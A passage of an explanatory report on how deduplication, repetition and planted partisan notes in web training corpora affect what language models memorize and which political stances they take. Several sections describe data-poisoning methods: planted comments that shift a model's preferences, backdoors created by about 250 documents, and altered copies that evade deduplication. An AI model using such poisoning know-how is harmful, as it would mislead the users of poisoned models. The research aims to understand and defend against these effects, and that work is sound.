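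To find out why, they looked at a snapshot from 2013. Joint deduplication had kept about 31 billion of its tokens and removed about 460 billion. They deduplicated the removed part by itself, which left 171 billion tokens. They then trained one model on the kept text and another on those 171 billion tokens, and the second model did better. The kept text contained more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted pages.

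Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens, and a model trained on them matched the one trained on RefinedWeb. URL matching and three ways of removing repeated lines were then tried across snapshots. Each discarded between 71.5% and 85% of the remaining tokens and made the model worse.

For example, suppose 100 good pages stay online through ten snapshots, and each snapshot also contains 10 junk pages that are gone by the next. Deduplicating each snapshot separately leaves 1,000 captures of good pages and 100 of junk, so 9% of the data is junk. Deduplicating all ten together leaves 100 of each, so the share of junk rises to 50%. The oldest snapshot would keep only junk, because all its good pages also appear in newer ones. The repeated captures were therefore useful, because they gave more weight to pages that stayed on the web.

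Penedo and colleagues think that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of documents, and that removing clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment can't show how much repetition is too much. If 100 snapshots were identical, a sample of 350 billion tokens would contain each document less than twice on average, while a model trained on all 20 trillion would process each one 100 times. The benchmarks also didn't measure political slant.

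### One wire story in many snapshots

Suppose the wage story appears on 20 sites, each with slightly different wording, and all 20 pages stay online through ten snapshots. Deduplicating everything together leaves one copy. FineWeb leaves up to ten, one per snapshot. Olmo 3's developers ran MinHash in batches, which leaves about 15. They also split the later search for repeated passages into more than 50 batches, so only about a fifth of those 15 pages would share a batch with another copy, and the rest would keep the full report.

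Under FineWeb's recipe, the number of copies of a news article in the corpus depends on how long the article stays available to the crawler, and hardly at all on how many sites publish it. A report that 100 sites publish and soon delete may appear once, while an article that a single site keeps online for years may appear dozens of times.

This could favour framed copies. Suppose 19 newspapers run the wage story with their own datelines and delete it after two snapshots, while the campaign group keeps its framed version online for 30. The framed version has a one-in-20 chance of being kept in each of the first two snapshots and is the only copy in the other 28. On average, 28.1 of the 30 copies kept, or 94%, are framed.

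If a developer instead keeps one page from each set of identical captures and then picks one of the 20 pages at random, the chance of picking a framed copy is 5%. These lifetimes are invented, and the effect would reverse if newspapers kept their archives online longer than partisan sites do. A newspaper that starts blocking crawlers has the same effect as one that deletes its pages.

### Repeating pages that have many copies

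FineWeb's result suggests that repeated pages are better than average, and some developers use this deliberately. *Olmo 3* describes the number of duplicates as a weak sign of quality and cites *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) for it. But the sign seems to reverse for very large clusters:

- *FineWeb2* reports that the most duplicated documents are generally of lower quality.
- *Zyda-2* (2024) reports that large clusters usually contain repeated advertisements or templates for licence agreements. DCLM-baseline still had one cluster of nearly a million documents, apparently from advertising.
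- *CMASS* (2026) describes an audit of a training corpus called ClimbMix. The largest groups of identical documents were nearly all website boilerplate and failed extractions. Almost 20% of documents with fewer than 32 tokens had an exact duplicate, compared with 0.32% of those with more than 16,384.

A popular agency report, with dozens or hundreds of copies, falls between these extremes, and the number of copies may only reflect how many customers the agency has.

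*Fine PT-PT Web* limits the influence of large clusters by capping their weight. The FineWeb2 developers instead measured what share of documents from clusters of each size failed their quality filters, and repeated documents less often if the failure rate for that size was high. That should keep advertising templates from dominating, but it would not separate a neutral report from a copy with partisan framing, since the filters don't test for slant.

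Weighting pages by cluster size can undo one distortion that deduplication introduces. In the earlier example of an agency report with 100 copies and an exclusive with two, deduplication raised the expected share of framed text from about 6% to 27.5%. If the developer repeats each surviving page in proportion to the size of its cluster, the expected share returns to about 6%. With a cap of ten repetitions, it is 12.5%. The correction works only if cluster size reflects the number of republishers, but in most corpora clusters also include repeated captures of the same page.

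The Olmo 3 developers discarded the duplicate counts and decided on repetition later, using a classifier that scores page quality. Within each topic, they dropped the lowest-scoring 40%. There is little evidence that removing duplicates first makes later repetition safer. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, a corpus with further deduplication scored lower than DCLM-baseline after one pass through the data, 53.3 against 55.0 on a general set of benchmarks. After ten passes it was slightly ahead, 49.5 against 49.0, but still behind on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

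Under the Olmo 3 recipe, a wire story's weight therefore depends on its score, not on how many sites ran it. The developers trained the classifier to recognise text like chatbot conversations, instructions and simple explanations of difficult subjects. A short agency report might score lower than a version with several added paragraphs giving a partisan explanation of what the vote means for readers. The classifier is public, so a researcher could check this by scoring both versions of a few hundred stories.

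## What repetition does to a model's memory

When the New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, it filed a 127-page exhibit in which GPT-4 continued the newspaper's articles word for word from their opening sentences, according to Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?*. A model is more likely to memorize a widely republished article, which exists in many copies, than an editor's note that appears on a single page. Experiments on repetition give some idea of how large the difference is.

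### Early measurements

Lee and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters each: one on C4 as released, one on C4 without near-duplicate documents, and one on C4 without repeated passages of 50 tokens or more. They then generated 100,000 samples from each model without a prompt and counted the tokens that belonged to a run of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. After one pass through the training data, these tokens made up 1.93%, 0.19% and 0.14% of the output, respectively, so removing duplicates cut copying by a factor of ten or more.

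Lee and colleagues found similar copying in GROVER, a model trained on news articles from RealNews. Copied runs made up 1.38% of its output. Copying was much more frequent with prompts. When they gave the first of their own models 32 tokens from a document with duplicates, its output closely matched the real continuation over 40% of the time.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, measured how often models reproduce a sequence depending on how many times it appears in the training data. They generated text from models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and searched it for 100-character sequences from the training data. A sequence that appeared ten times in the data turned up about 1,000 times as often in the generated text as a sequence that appeared once. If the models had reflected the frequencies in their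 data, it would have turned up only ten times as often.

That thousandfold difference may overstate the effect of repetition itself. If the curve has the same slope throughout, doubling the number of copies should multiply the rate by about eight. But when Kandpal and colleagues doubled their smallest model's exposure to every sequence by training it for twice as many passes through the data, the rate only tripled. One possible reason is that web text with many copies, such as licences and advertisements, is also easier to predict. Counting naturally occurring duplicates can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of predictability.

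Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) used a stricter test in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They call a passage extractable if a model that always chooses the most likely next token produces it exactly when given the words that precede it in the training data. They tested the GPT-Neo models, which learned from the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection, on passages that occurred there between 2 and about 900 times. They prompted the models with all but the last 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether the models produced those 50 exactly.

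The share of extractable passages rose with the logarithm of the number of copies, so each doubling added roughly the same number of percentage points. At 100 copies, the 2.7-billion-parameter model could complete 53.6% of the passages from a 150-token prompt. A tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points. Longer prompts raised the largest model's success rate from 33% at 50 tokens to 65% at 450. Guesswork explains little of this, because GPT-2 models trained on different data completed only about 6% of the test passages, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

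All three papers report that deduplication reduces memorization, but they tested the same family of 1.5-billion-parameter models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Kandpal and colleagues found that the model trained without repeated passages emitted about 20 times less training text. Carlini and colleagues found that memorization fell from 3.6% to 1.2% for passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original data, but deduplication didn't help for passages with more than about 100 copies. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the deduplication software missed altered versions of the most repeated text.

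Repetition can also reduce a model's general performance. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) reports that repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times reduced the performance of a model with 800 million parameters to that of a model half its size, although 90% of the training tokens were unique. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) found that the harm grows faster than the number of repetitions, and most steeply for large models with little unique text. The models still learned something from repeated tokens, which fits the practice of repeating good pages a few times. These results give developers a reason to limit repetition, but they concern general performance, not political slant.

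### Planting copies at random

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem with natural duplicates by choosing the number of copies at random. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of DCLM-baseline. For each model, they trained a second one on the same text plus inserted passages. Each passage was inserted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Some passages came from Wikipedia articles about recent events, used as a substitute for news, and others came from books, biographies and test questions.

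According to Wei and colleagues, the planted text made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus, well below the 3% at which *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* found serious damage. The planted text did not make the models worse at general tasks.

Wei and colleagues' main result is that memorization depends on how often a passage appears relative to the size of the corpus. The same number of copies left a weaker memory in the models trained on 500 billion tokens than in those trained on 100 billion, an effect they call dilution.

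Meta trained Llama 3, a commercial model, on about 15 trillion tokens, 150 times as many as the smaller Hubble corpus contains. If only relative frequency mattered, 150 copies of a licence notice in Llama 3's data would be memorized about as well as one copy in that corpus. The well over a hundred Daily Caller News Foundation notices that True Pundit published in 2017 would then have little effect by themselves. But larger models memorize more, which may help explain how the largest Llama 3.1 model could recite an RT article in DFRLab's test. A larger corpus and a larger model thus have opposite effects on the memorization of republished news, and the Hubble models are too small to show which effect is stronger in a commercial model.

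Wei and colleagues also planted text at different stages in the training of six more models and found that a model can forget text that doesn't recur later. A partisan page that a developer saves for the last stage of training should therefore leave a stronger memory than one that appears only near the start.

### How much an altered copy counts

These experiments counted exact copies, but many republished articles have small changes. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) measured how much an altered copy adds to a model's memory of the original.

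The researchers used one language model to write 200 passages of exactly 100 tokens, so that the wording would not already be in other models' training data. They tossed a coin to decide whether to plant each passage. If a passage was chosen, they put one exact copy and nine altered copies at random places in a public-domain book. They then took an existing model, usually GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters, and trained it further on 100 such books, a total of 8.8 million tokens.

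To test the model's memory, they compared how well it predicted each original passage with how well another model did. This gives a familiarity score for each passage. The overall result is the chance that a planted passage has a better score than one left out, which is 50% for guesswork and 100% for a perfect test. They repeated the training with different numbers of exact copies to find the number, ν, that gave the same result as one exact copy and nine altered ones. The weight of an altered copy is

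ρ = (ν − 1) / 9.

A weight of 1 means an altered copy counts as much as an exact one, and 0 means it adds nothing. In one run, each altered copy had 10 of its 100 tokens replaced, and the result matched 6.36 exact copies. The weight was therefore 5.36 / 9, or 0.60. The average over five runs was 0.65.

| Change to the 100-token passage | Weight of one altered copy |
| --- | --- |
| 1 token replaced | 0.90 |
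| 5 tokens replaced | 0.78 |
| 10 tokens replaced | 0.65 |
| 20 tokens replaced | 0.45 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.19 |
| 1 random token inserted between 20-token pieces | 0.83 |
| 10 random tokens inserted between 20-token pieces | 0.70 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

The weights were similar in models from Google, Microsoft and Meta, and they changed little when the team varied the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. But all the models were small, and the team chose learning rates that produced a lot of memorization, so the weights are a better guide to how copies compare with one another than to how much a commercial model memorizes.

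The familiarity test is also much more sensitive than a recitation test. With ten exact copies, the familiarity test ranked a planted passage above an unplanted one 96% of the time, but the same model could recite the second half of only 4 passages out of 100. Altered copies made recitation more accurate. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, a common measure of similarity between the model's continuation and the real one was 0.06 after a single copy, 0.17 after the original plus nine copies with ten replaced tokens, and 0.31 after ten exact copies.

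### One report with different notes

A note above or below an article leaves the report's wording unchanged. Each page with such a note therefore counts as roughly a full copy of any passage in the middle of the report, while the note appears only once.

Take a 100-token passage from the middle of the wage story and suppose that ten sites publish the story:

- Six run the passage unchanged, including the campaign group with its note about the diner.
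- Two replace five tokens with loaded words such as "union bosses".
- One edits the passage more heavily and replaces 20 tokens.
- One has GPT-4o rewrite it.

With the measured weights, these add up to

6 + 2 × 0.78 + 0.45 + 0.34 = 8.35.

The model should memorize the agency's wording about as well as if it had been trained on eight exact copies. This assumes that the effects of different kinds of altered copies add up, which Shilov and colleagues did not test. The note about the diner appears only once, and Carlini and colleagues found that models rarely memorize text that occurs once in their training data. Partisan republishing therefore strengthens the model's memory of the neutral report far more than its memory of any single note.

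Deduplication can remove this advantage. If MinHash keeps only the campaign group's page, both the report and the note have one copy.

Stock slogans and appeals behave differently. Imagine that a site puts the same 100-token appeal under 200 articles and changes five tokens each time to name the bill in question. One exact copy and 199 altered ones would count as

1 + 199 × 0.78 ≈ 156

exact copies. The experiments used only ten copies, so this is an extrapolation, but it shows why a slogan with a few variable words could be much easier to memorize than a one-off note.

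Such variation also helps text get past deduplication. In an earlier version of the study, *Mosaic Memory* (2024), Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye spread four replacements evenly through each 100-token passage. The altered passages escaped the usual search for identical runs of 50 tokens, yet the model memorized them nearly as well as exact copies. The 2026 paper warns that someone could use the same technique to make models memorize biased opinions or misinformation.

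Altered copies are common in training data, at least for text that is already repeated many times. Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a corpus whose makers had removed near-duplicate documents. They picked 100 passages that each had about 1,000 exact copies. On average, each also had about 4,000 altered copies that differed by no more than 14 insertions, deletions or replacements of tokens. Removing identical runs of 50 tokens would still leave about 2,500 altered copies per passage that differed by no more than 20 such changes. Their examples include software licences, book excerpts and formulaic Wikipedia articles about French towns. A typical news story has far fewer copies, so these figures apply more to notices and slogans than to the articles above them.

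Changed words inside the report are harder to assess. Fox News replaced "gender-affirming care" in AP articles but left most of the surrounding text alone, so training on its version reinforces a model's memory of the AP's other sentences. At the altered phrase, a model trained on 19 copies with the AP's term and one with Fox's should give the AP's term a much higher probability. A recitation test that always takes the most likely word would then never produce the Fox version, even though the model had been trained on it.

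### Wording and meaning

Shilov and colleagues also tested whether a model memorizes wording or meaning. When they replaced ten tokens with plausible alternatives, the weight was 0.65, compared with 0.54 for random words. Preserving the meaning therefore raised the weight, but by less than changing five fewer tokens did. Paraphrases had low weights, which were higher when they shared more four-token phrases with the original. Shilov and colleagues conclude that memorization depends mainly on shared wording.

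This may be less true of larger models. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) find in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that documents with the same meaning, such as translations, act increasingly like exact duplicates as models become more capable. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that the balance could differ in larger models trained from scratch. Their smallest model also gave altered copies slightly more weight than the larger ones, which is consistent with small models relying more on exact wording.

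The two findings also concern somewhat different things. Shilov and colleagues tested whether paraphrases make the original wording more familiar to a model. A model could learn a great deal from a paraphrase without becoming much more familiar with that wording. DC Weekly, for example, used an OpenAI model to rewrite news with a slant. Its rewrites probably add little to a model's memory of the stolen articles' wording, but they could still teach it the claims they share with those articles.

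### Reciting a sentence and using what it says

A model that can finish the sentence "The state senate voted 21 to 19 to" with "raise the minimum wage" may still be unable to say how many senators opposed the increase. It needs only the order of the words to finish the sentence, but to answer the question it needs an association between the vote and the number that still works when the wording changes.

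*Physics of Language Models* (2023) reports an experiment with biographies of invented people. When the training data had only one version of each biography, a model could memorize the text but could rarely answer questions about the person, even after training on questions about other people. When the data had several versions of each biography, with different wording and sentence order, the model could answer most of the questions. The variation seems to have taught the model to link each fact to the person's name instead of to the preceding words.

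*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) inserted new facts into the training data of OLMo, an open model, and checked after each training step how much probability the model gave to the right answers. Every exposure to a fact raised that probability immediately, and then the model partly forgot. The increase was largest for the original sentence, smaller for a reworded one, and smallest for questions that required combining several facts. The model also forgot facts faster when it had read them in identical wording than when it had read them in paraphrase.

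Exact repetition is a good way to make a model recite a passage, and varied repetition is a better way to teach it something it can use. Most memorization tests measure recitation, but a political association is closer to knowledge the model can use.

### Do different framings teach more than identical copies?

These results suggest that a model could learn a judgement more effectively from 20 different wordings than from 20 copies of one. Suppose 20 sites publish the wage story, each with its own note against the bill. Each note appears only once, so the model is unlikely to recite any of them, but it could still learn the judgement they share. Deduplication would widen the difference between varied and identical notes, since it removes identical copies more reliably.

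The comparison with the biographies is imperfect because those restatements all gave the same facts about the same person. Real notes might predict job losses, complain about prices or insult a senator, so they would share a negative tone more than any specific claim. Some sites might also praise the bill, and a model trained on notes from both sides could learn that the bill is controversial without linking it to either praise or criticism.

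The amount of text is another problem. The biographies made up nearly all the training data in that experiment, while 20 notes would be a tiny part of a corpus of trillions of tokens. The Hubble results suggest that a model remembers little of such a small amount of text, and the OLMo experiment suggests that whatever it learns will fade unless similar text keeps appearing. Opposition to minimum wages keeps appearing, but mostly in opinion columns and social media posts, so it would be hard to attribute the result to the notes.

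A judgement also differs from a fact such as a birthplace because it expresses a particular speaker's view. To predict web text well, a model has to learn what both a trade union and a taxpayers' campaign group would write about the same vote. Training on the partisan notes added to republished news could therefore improve its predictions of the campaign group's pages without changing its answers to neutral questions.

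The argument is strongest where many pages restate one specific claim, and much weaker for scattered notes by unconnected editors. The CopyCop network, which rewrites news with AI in bulk, could deliberately produce many wordings of such a claim. None of these experiments kept a news report fixed and varied only the notes around it. Wei and colleagues have released models trained on paraphrases of their planted text, which researchers could use to test part of the argument.

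### What a recited note can prove

Recitation tests can easily miss a partisan note. If the note comes after the article, the obvious prompt is the end of the article. But 20 copies of the article may continue in 20 different ways, and a model that always chooses the most likely word will usually give the most common ending, such as an agency credit. If the note comes before the article, the article doesn't lead into it, so a researcher would have to use the first words of the note as the prompt, and therefore know the note in advance.

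A successful test doesn't prove the source either. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* reports that a model can complete a passage exactly even when the usual search for matching phrases finds no copy in its training data. The results for altered copies suggest how, since a model can piece a passage together from similar versions. A recited slogan is therefore good evidence that the model was trained on the slogan or something close to it and retained it, but it may not identify the page it came from.

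Reciting a text reveals even less about a model's political judgements. A model that completes the Daily Caller News Foundation's notice, including the words "independent and nonpartisan", might still describe the foundation as conservative when asked.

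## Whether the politics of training text shows up in models

A model's political judgement is harder to trace to its training text than a sentence it repeats word for word, because no single passage contains the judgement. Researchers can compare the political balance of a corpus with the answers of a model trained on it, or train a model on chosen text and see how its answers change.

### The political balance of four corpora

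In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) estimated how much left-leaning and right-leaning text several open models learned from. They drew random documents from Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3, the corpora for the main and final parts of Olmo 3's pretraining. They also sampled RefinedWeb, used to train Falcon 2, and the deduplicated Pile, used to train one version of Pythia. After excluding code, mathematics and non-English text, they had about 474,000 documents from Dolma 3 and between 175,000 and 194,000 from each of the other corpora.

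Two language models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If only one model labelled a document as partisan, the document received that label. If one labelled it left-leaning and the other right-leaning, it received Gemma's label. The neutral label covered both balanced political text and non-political text.

| Corpus | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio of left to right |
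| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dolma 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |

Olmo 3's developers then used two more datasets for post-training, the stage that turns the base model into an assistant. These datasets contained less political text, but that text was more lopsided, with ratios of 6.28 and 4.46.

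On 2,923 news articles that people had already labelled, the two classifiers together found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true ratios may be higher. Errors on neutral documents are a bigger worry because these make up about 94% of Dolma 3. If the classifiers wrongly labelled 2% of them as left- or right-leaning, the mistakes would account for nearly a third of the political documents in the table. They made this mistake on 14% of the neutral news articles. The rate is surely lower for recipes and product pages, but a second test, on general web documents, included no neutral ones and so can't show how much lower.

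Ceron and colleagues also counted pages from known news outlets, which doesn't require a classifier. Left-leaning outlets supplied between 80% and 86% of the matched pages in the three corpora that record web addresses. But 74 of the 94 outlets on the list (79%) counted as left-leaning, so the result is close to what equal numbers of pages from every outlet would produce.

### From documents to policy positions

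To compare the text with the models, Ceron and colleagues chose eight policy issues, such as a larger welfare state, stricter migration policy, and law and order. Another language model judged whether each document supported or opposed each policy. If S documents support a policy and O oppose it, the corpus has a stance of

(S − O) / (S + O).

In the RefinedWeb sample, 839 documents supported stronger environmental protection and 217 opposed it, for a stance score of 0.59. On restrictive migration policy, 234 documents were in support and 280 were opposed, for a score of only −0.09.

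They measured the models' stances with 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. One statement proposes free childcare for at least three days a week. They combined six wordings of each statement with 12 instructions and sampled 30 answers to each combination, or 2,160 answers per statement. The averages also range from −1 to 1.

Across seven pairs of models and training datasets, the stances of the model and its data had an average correlation of 0.88. The correlation was 0.92 between the Olmo 3 base model and Dolma 3, 0.88 between Falcon 2 and RefinedWeb, and 0.66 between Pythia and the Pile. The last figure was not statistically significant, partly because Pythia gave many unusable answers. Five of the seven pairs are versions of Olmo 3 with their own datasets, so the results are far from independent.

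### What a correlation over eight issues can show

Each of these correlations is based on only eight points. The usual way to find a 95% confidence interval is to convert the correlation r to artanh r, add and subtract

1.96 / √(n − 3),

and convert the results back. With n = 8, a correlation of 0.88 has an interval from 0.46 to 0.98. The true relationship could therefore be nearly perfect or fairly modest.

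The choice of issues also makes a high correlation easy to get. Support is the left-leaning position on four of the issues and the right-leaning one on the other four. A model that leaned left equally strongly on all eight, with no difference between migration and the environment, would have a correlation of 0.91 with RefinedWeb, slightly higher than Falcon 2's 0.88. Falcon 2's correlation may therefore mean little more than that the corpus and the model both lean left overall.

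The study also doesn't show whether a model reflects its own corpus or web text in general, because the four pretraining corpora have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. Olmo 3's stances correlate at 0.92 with Dolma 3's, which correlate at 0.96 with RefinedWeb's. Olmo 3's stances must therefore correlate at 0.76 or higher with RefinedWeb's, even though Olmo 3's developers did not use that corpus. Ceron and colleagues say that their results are associations and don't show that changing the data would change the model.

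The study also doesn't isolate duplicates or added notes. The classifiers gave each document one label, so the newspaper's wage story and the campaign group's version with a one-line note might both count as neutral. The only Pythia model in the study was trained on deduplicated text. A researcher could adapt the method by classifying republished copies with and without their notes and counting how often the label changes.

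### Supreme Court cases

Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, compared models' answers about 32 US Supreme Court cases with people's answers and with text from five corpora. The cases covered subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty, and an earlier survey had asked at least 1,500 people about each one. The researchers put the same questions to eight models, 30 times per case. They then searched the corpora (Dolma, RedPajama, OSCAR, C4 and the Pile) for keywords from each case, and had Llama 3 70B score every document they found from 1 to 5 for how far it supported the court's decision.

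Only two of the eight models, both versions of OLMo, were certainly trained on one of these corpora in the form the researchers searched. Their answers correlated with Dolma at 0.63 and 0.57, and matched it significantly better than they matched the survey respondents. With 32 cases, the confidence interval for 0.63 runs from 0.36 to 0.80. This correlation is lower than those Ceron and colleagues reported, but it is more precise and probably more believable.

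Results for the other models were mixed. Llama 3 70B had a correlation of 0.53 with RedPajama and 0.48 with Democratic respondents, a difference too small to show which it resembles more. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, had no significant correlation with any corpus it was paired with. GPT-4o's answers matched Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR better than they did the public, although OpenAI has not disclosed the model's training data. This again suggests that large web corpora have similar politics, and that a model can match one without having learned from it.

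Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation with post-training data, whereas Ceron and colleagues found their highest correlation, 0.96, with that kind of data. The difference may come from the questions, since Xu and colleagues asked about specific Supreme Court rulings and Ceron and colleagues asked about broad policies.

News agencies report widely on Supreme Court rulings, so the keyword searches probably found many republished copies. If 20 sites ran the same report, it could count 20 times in the average score. The researchers did not separate copies from other documents, and Llama's scores are too rough to measure the effect of a short note. On 80 documents that people had also scored, the rank correlation between Llama's scores and theirs was 0.68. *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) also relates the politics of the C4 corpus to the behaviour of models, using keywords on narrow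 topics.

### Further training on partisan news

The best-known experiment that changes the training text itself is in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023). They used *continued pretraining*, which means training an existing model further to predict the text of chosen documents. They trained separate copies of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news, and on Reddit posts divided the same way.

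The researchers measured the political leanings of RoBERTa and GPT-2 with the Political Compass, an online test of 62 statements that produces an economic and a social score, each from −10 to 10. RoBERTa fills in missing words, so they gave it each statement followed by "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "oppose". GPT-2 wrote a response to each statement, and a classifier judged whether it agreed.

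Training on left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left and training on right-leaning text moved them to the right, but most shifts were small. News changed RoBERTa's social score by an average of 0.64 points and its economic score by 0.90, while Reddit posts changed them by 1.60 and 0.61. In the most extreme case, left-leaning Reddit posts moved the social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Training on more text and for more passes did not push the model to either end of the scale.

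The training text was also much more partisan than most republished news. It consisted of articles from left-leaning or right-leaning outlets, while a framed copy may be a neutral agency report with two lines of opinion. The models were trained on this text last, so no later training could weaken its effect. Adding partisan notes to a small fraction of ordinary pretraining text would probably change RoBERTa's scores much less than the partisan news did.

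Feng and colleagues also turned the partisan versions of RoBERTa into detectors of false political claims. Detectors based on left-leaning models were stricter with claims from right-leaning media and more lenient with claims from left-leaning media, while those based on right-leaning models did the opposite. Partisan text can therefore change how a model judges a claim even if its questionnaire score barely changes.

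RoBERTa and GPT-2 are much smaller than current models, and no newer study appears to vary the slant, amount and repetition of English-language political news in pretraining. The closest political experiment gives a model continued pretraining on scripted Chinese news, and the closest experiment on the amount of text is about brands.

### How much planted text changes a preference

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether someone could influence a model by posting comments on other people's websites. A comment resembles an editor's note in that someone other than the author adds it to the page.

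Researchers found comments on 3.4% of the pages in a Common Crawl sample. In a simulation, text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments passed the filters that Olmo 3's developers used. About 0.13% of pages would therefore add a planted comment to the corpus. Removing duplicate documents did not change this result. But the sample had only 182,000 of the crawl's billions of pages, so it would contain few copies of any one article. The result therefore doesn't show what deduplication does to a copy with added partisan text when copies without that text are also present.

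Graf and colleagues then pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on Dolma 3 web text mixed with statements that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. There were 40 short examples for each pair of companies, repeated until they made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of all tokens. The researchers measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a new statement favouring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped.

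The table shows the change in that score, in percentage points, compared with a model trained without planted text. The token counts are calculated from the length of training, about 40 tokens per parameter.

| Model | Planted share | Planted tokens | Base model | After instruction training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 | +5.5 |
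| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | +19.0 | +2.6 |

For the larger model, raising the planted share of the corpus from 0.01% to 0.1% had almost no further effect. Across the two models, the amount of change matched the number of planted tokens more closely than their share of the corpus. At a share of 0.001%, the larger model changed almost four times as much as the smaller one, and it was trained on 20 times as many planted tokens.

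This distinction affects how many partisan notes a propagandist would need to add to republished news. Suppose each note has 50 tokens and a commercial model trains on 15 trillion. If the share of text matters, it would take about 3 million notes with the same message to match the 0.001% condition. If the number of tokens matters, about 10,000 would match what the 1.3-billion-parameter model read. A network that rewrites news with AI could publish 10,000 such notes, but 3 million would be hard even for a large one. The Hubble experiments found that memorization depends on relative frequency, so 10,000 may be too few.

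The planted examples were also unusually effective as training data. Each stated a preference outright, often in answer to a question, and the test used very similar statements. Notes under news articles rarely repeat one comparison so consistently.

Most of the effect disappeared when Graf and colleagues trained the models to follow instructions, using data with no planted text. The 1.3-billion-parameter model kept less than 15% of its largest shift. Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3's political stances kept the same direction after post-training. These results are compatible because Olmo 3's post-training data leans the same way as its pretraining data and could have maintained the stances by itself.

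### Why a planted trigger is not an opinion

Earlier research, which Graf and colleagues summarise, found that about 250 planted documents can give a model a backdoor, whatever the size of the model or its corpus. A backdoor is a hidden rule, such as producing nonsense whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. Because the finding is about backdoors, it does not show that 250 partisan notes could change a model's politics.

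But an attacker can choose a trigger phrase that appears nowhere else in the training data. The 250 documents are then the model's only evidence of what follows the phrase, and learning the rule doesn't make its other predictions worse. By contrast, documents added to promote a political opinion would be only part of the corpus's text on that subject. In the RefinedWeb sample, 658 documents supported a larger welfare state and 310 opposed it. A corpus of a billion documents with the same proportions would have about 3.4 million in favour and 1.6 million against. Adding 250 more against would change the corpus's stance by about 0.0001.

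An obscure subject is closer to a trigger phrase in a data-poisoning attack. If the only pages about a local official are 20 copies of one article with hostile notes, no other text in the training data offsets those notes. Partisan republishing is therefore more likely to create associations with little-known people and events than to change a model's output on a widely discussed topic such as the minimum wage.

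### Whether models discount a partisan source

A reader who knows that a note comes from a taxpayers' campaign group can allow for the group's interests. But developers normally pretrain models on documents without information about their sources, so a model has to tell sources apart mainly by style, as *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark for media literacy, points out.

Framed copies are hard to identify by style because most of their text is in the flat style of a news agency. A model might learn that text full of insults is unreliable, but it could treat a calm one-sentence note as more reliable because it appears above an AP report. When Fox News replaced the AP's terms inside articles credited only to the AP, even a careful reader would have attributed the new terms to the agency.

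Some developers have tried adding each document's web address to the training text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a method that puts the address before the document for most of training and leaves it out for the final tenth, so that the model also works without addresses. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) confirms that models learn to predict text faster when they have the addresses. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that the site name and the rest of the address both help. The site name usually indicates a page's format and quality, and the rest indicates its topic.

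These experiments measured general performance, and faster learning doesn't prove that a model discounts weak sources. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* suggests that the model may learn faster because it learns to prioritise documents from useful sources, or because it organises what it learns better, without distinguishing good sources from bad. Labels generated from a document's topic worked about as well as web addresses, which suggests that at least part of the benefit comes from grouping similar documents. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, raise the possibility that models can learn to rely more on trustworthy sources without explicit instruction.

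Even if a model learned to discount text from a partisan site, the web address would not distinguish the agency's report from the note directly above it, because the address applies to the whole page. A better label would mark where the republisher's own text begins and ends, but text extraction often removes the information needed to make one.

### The two sets of Pythia models

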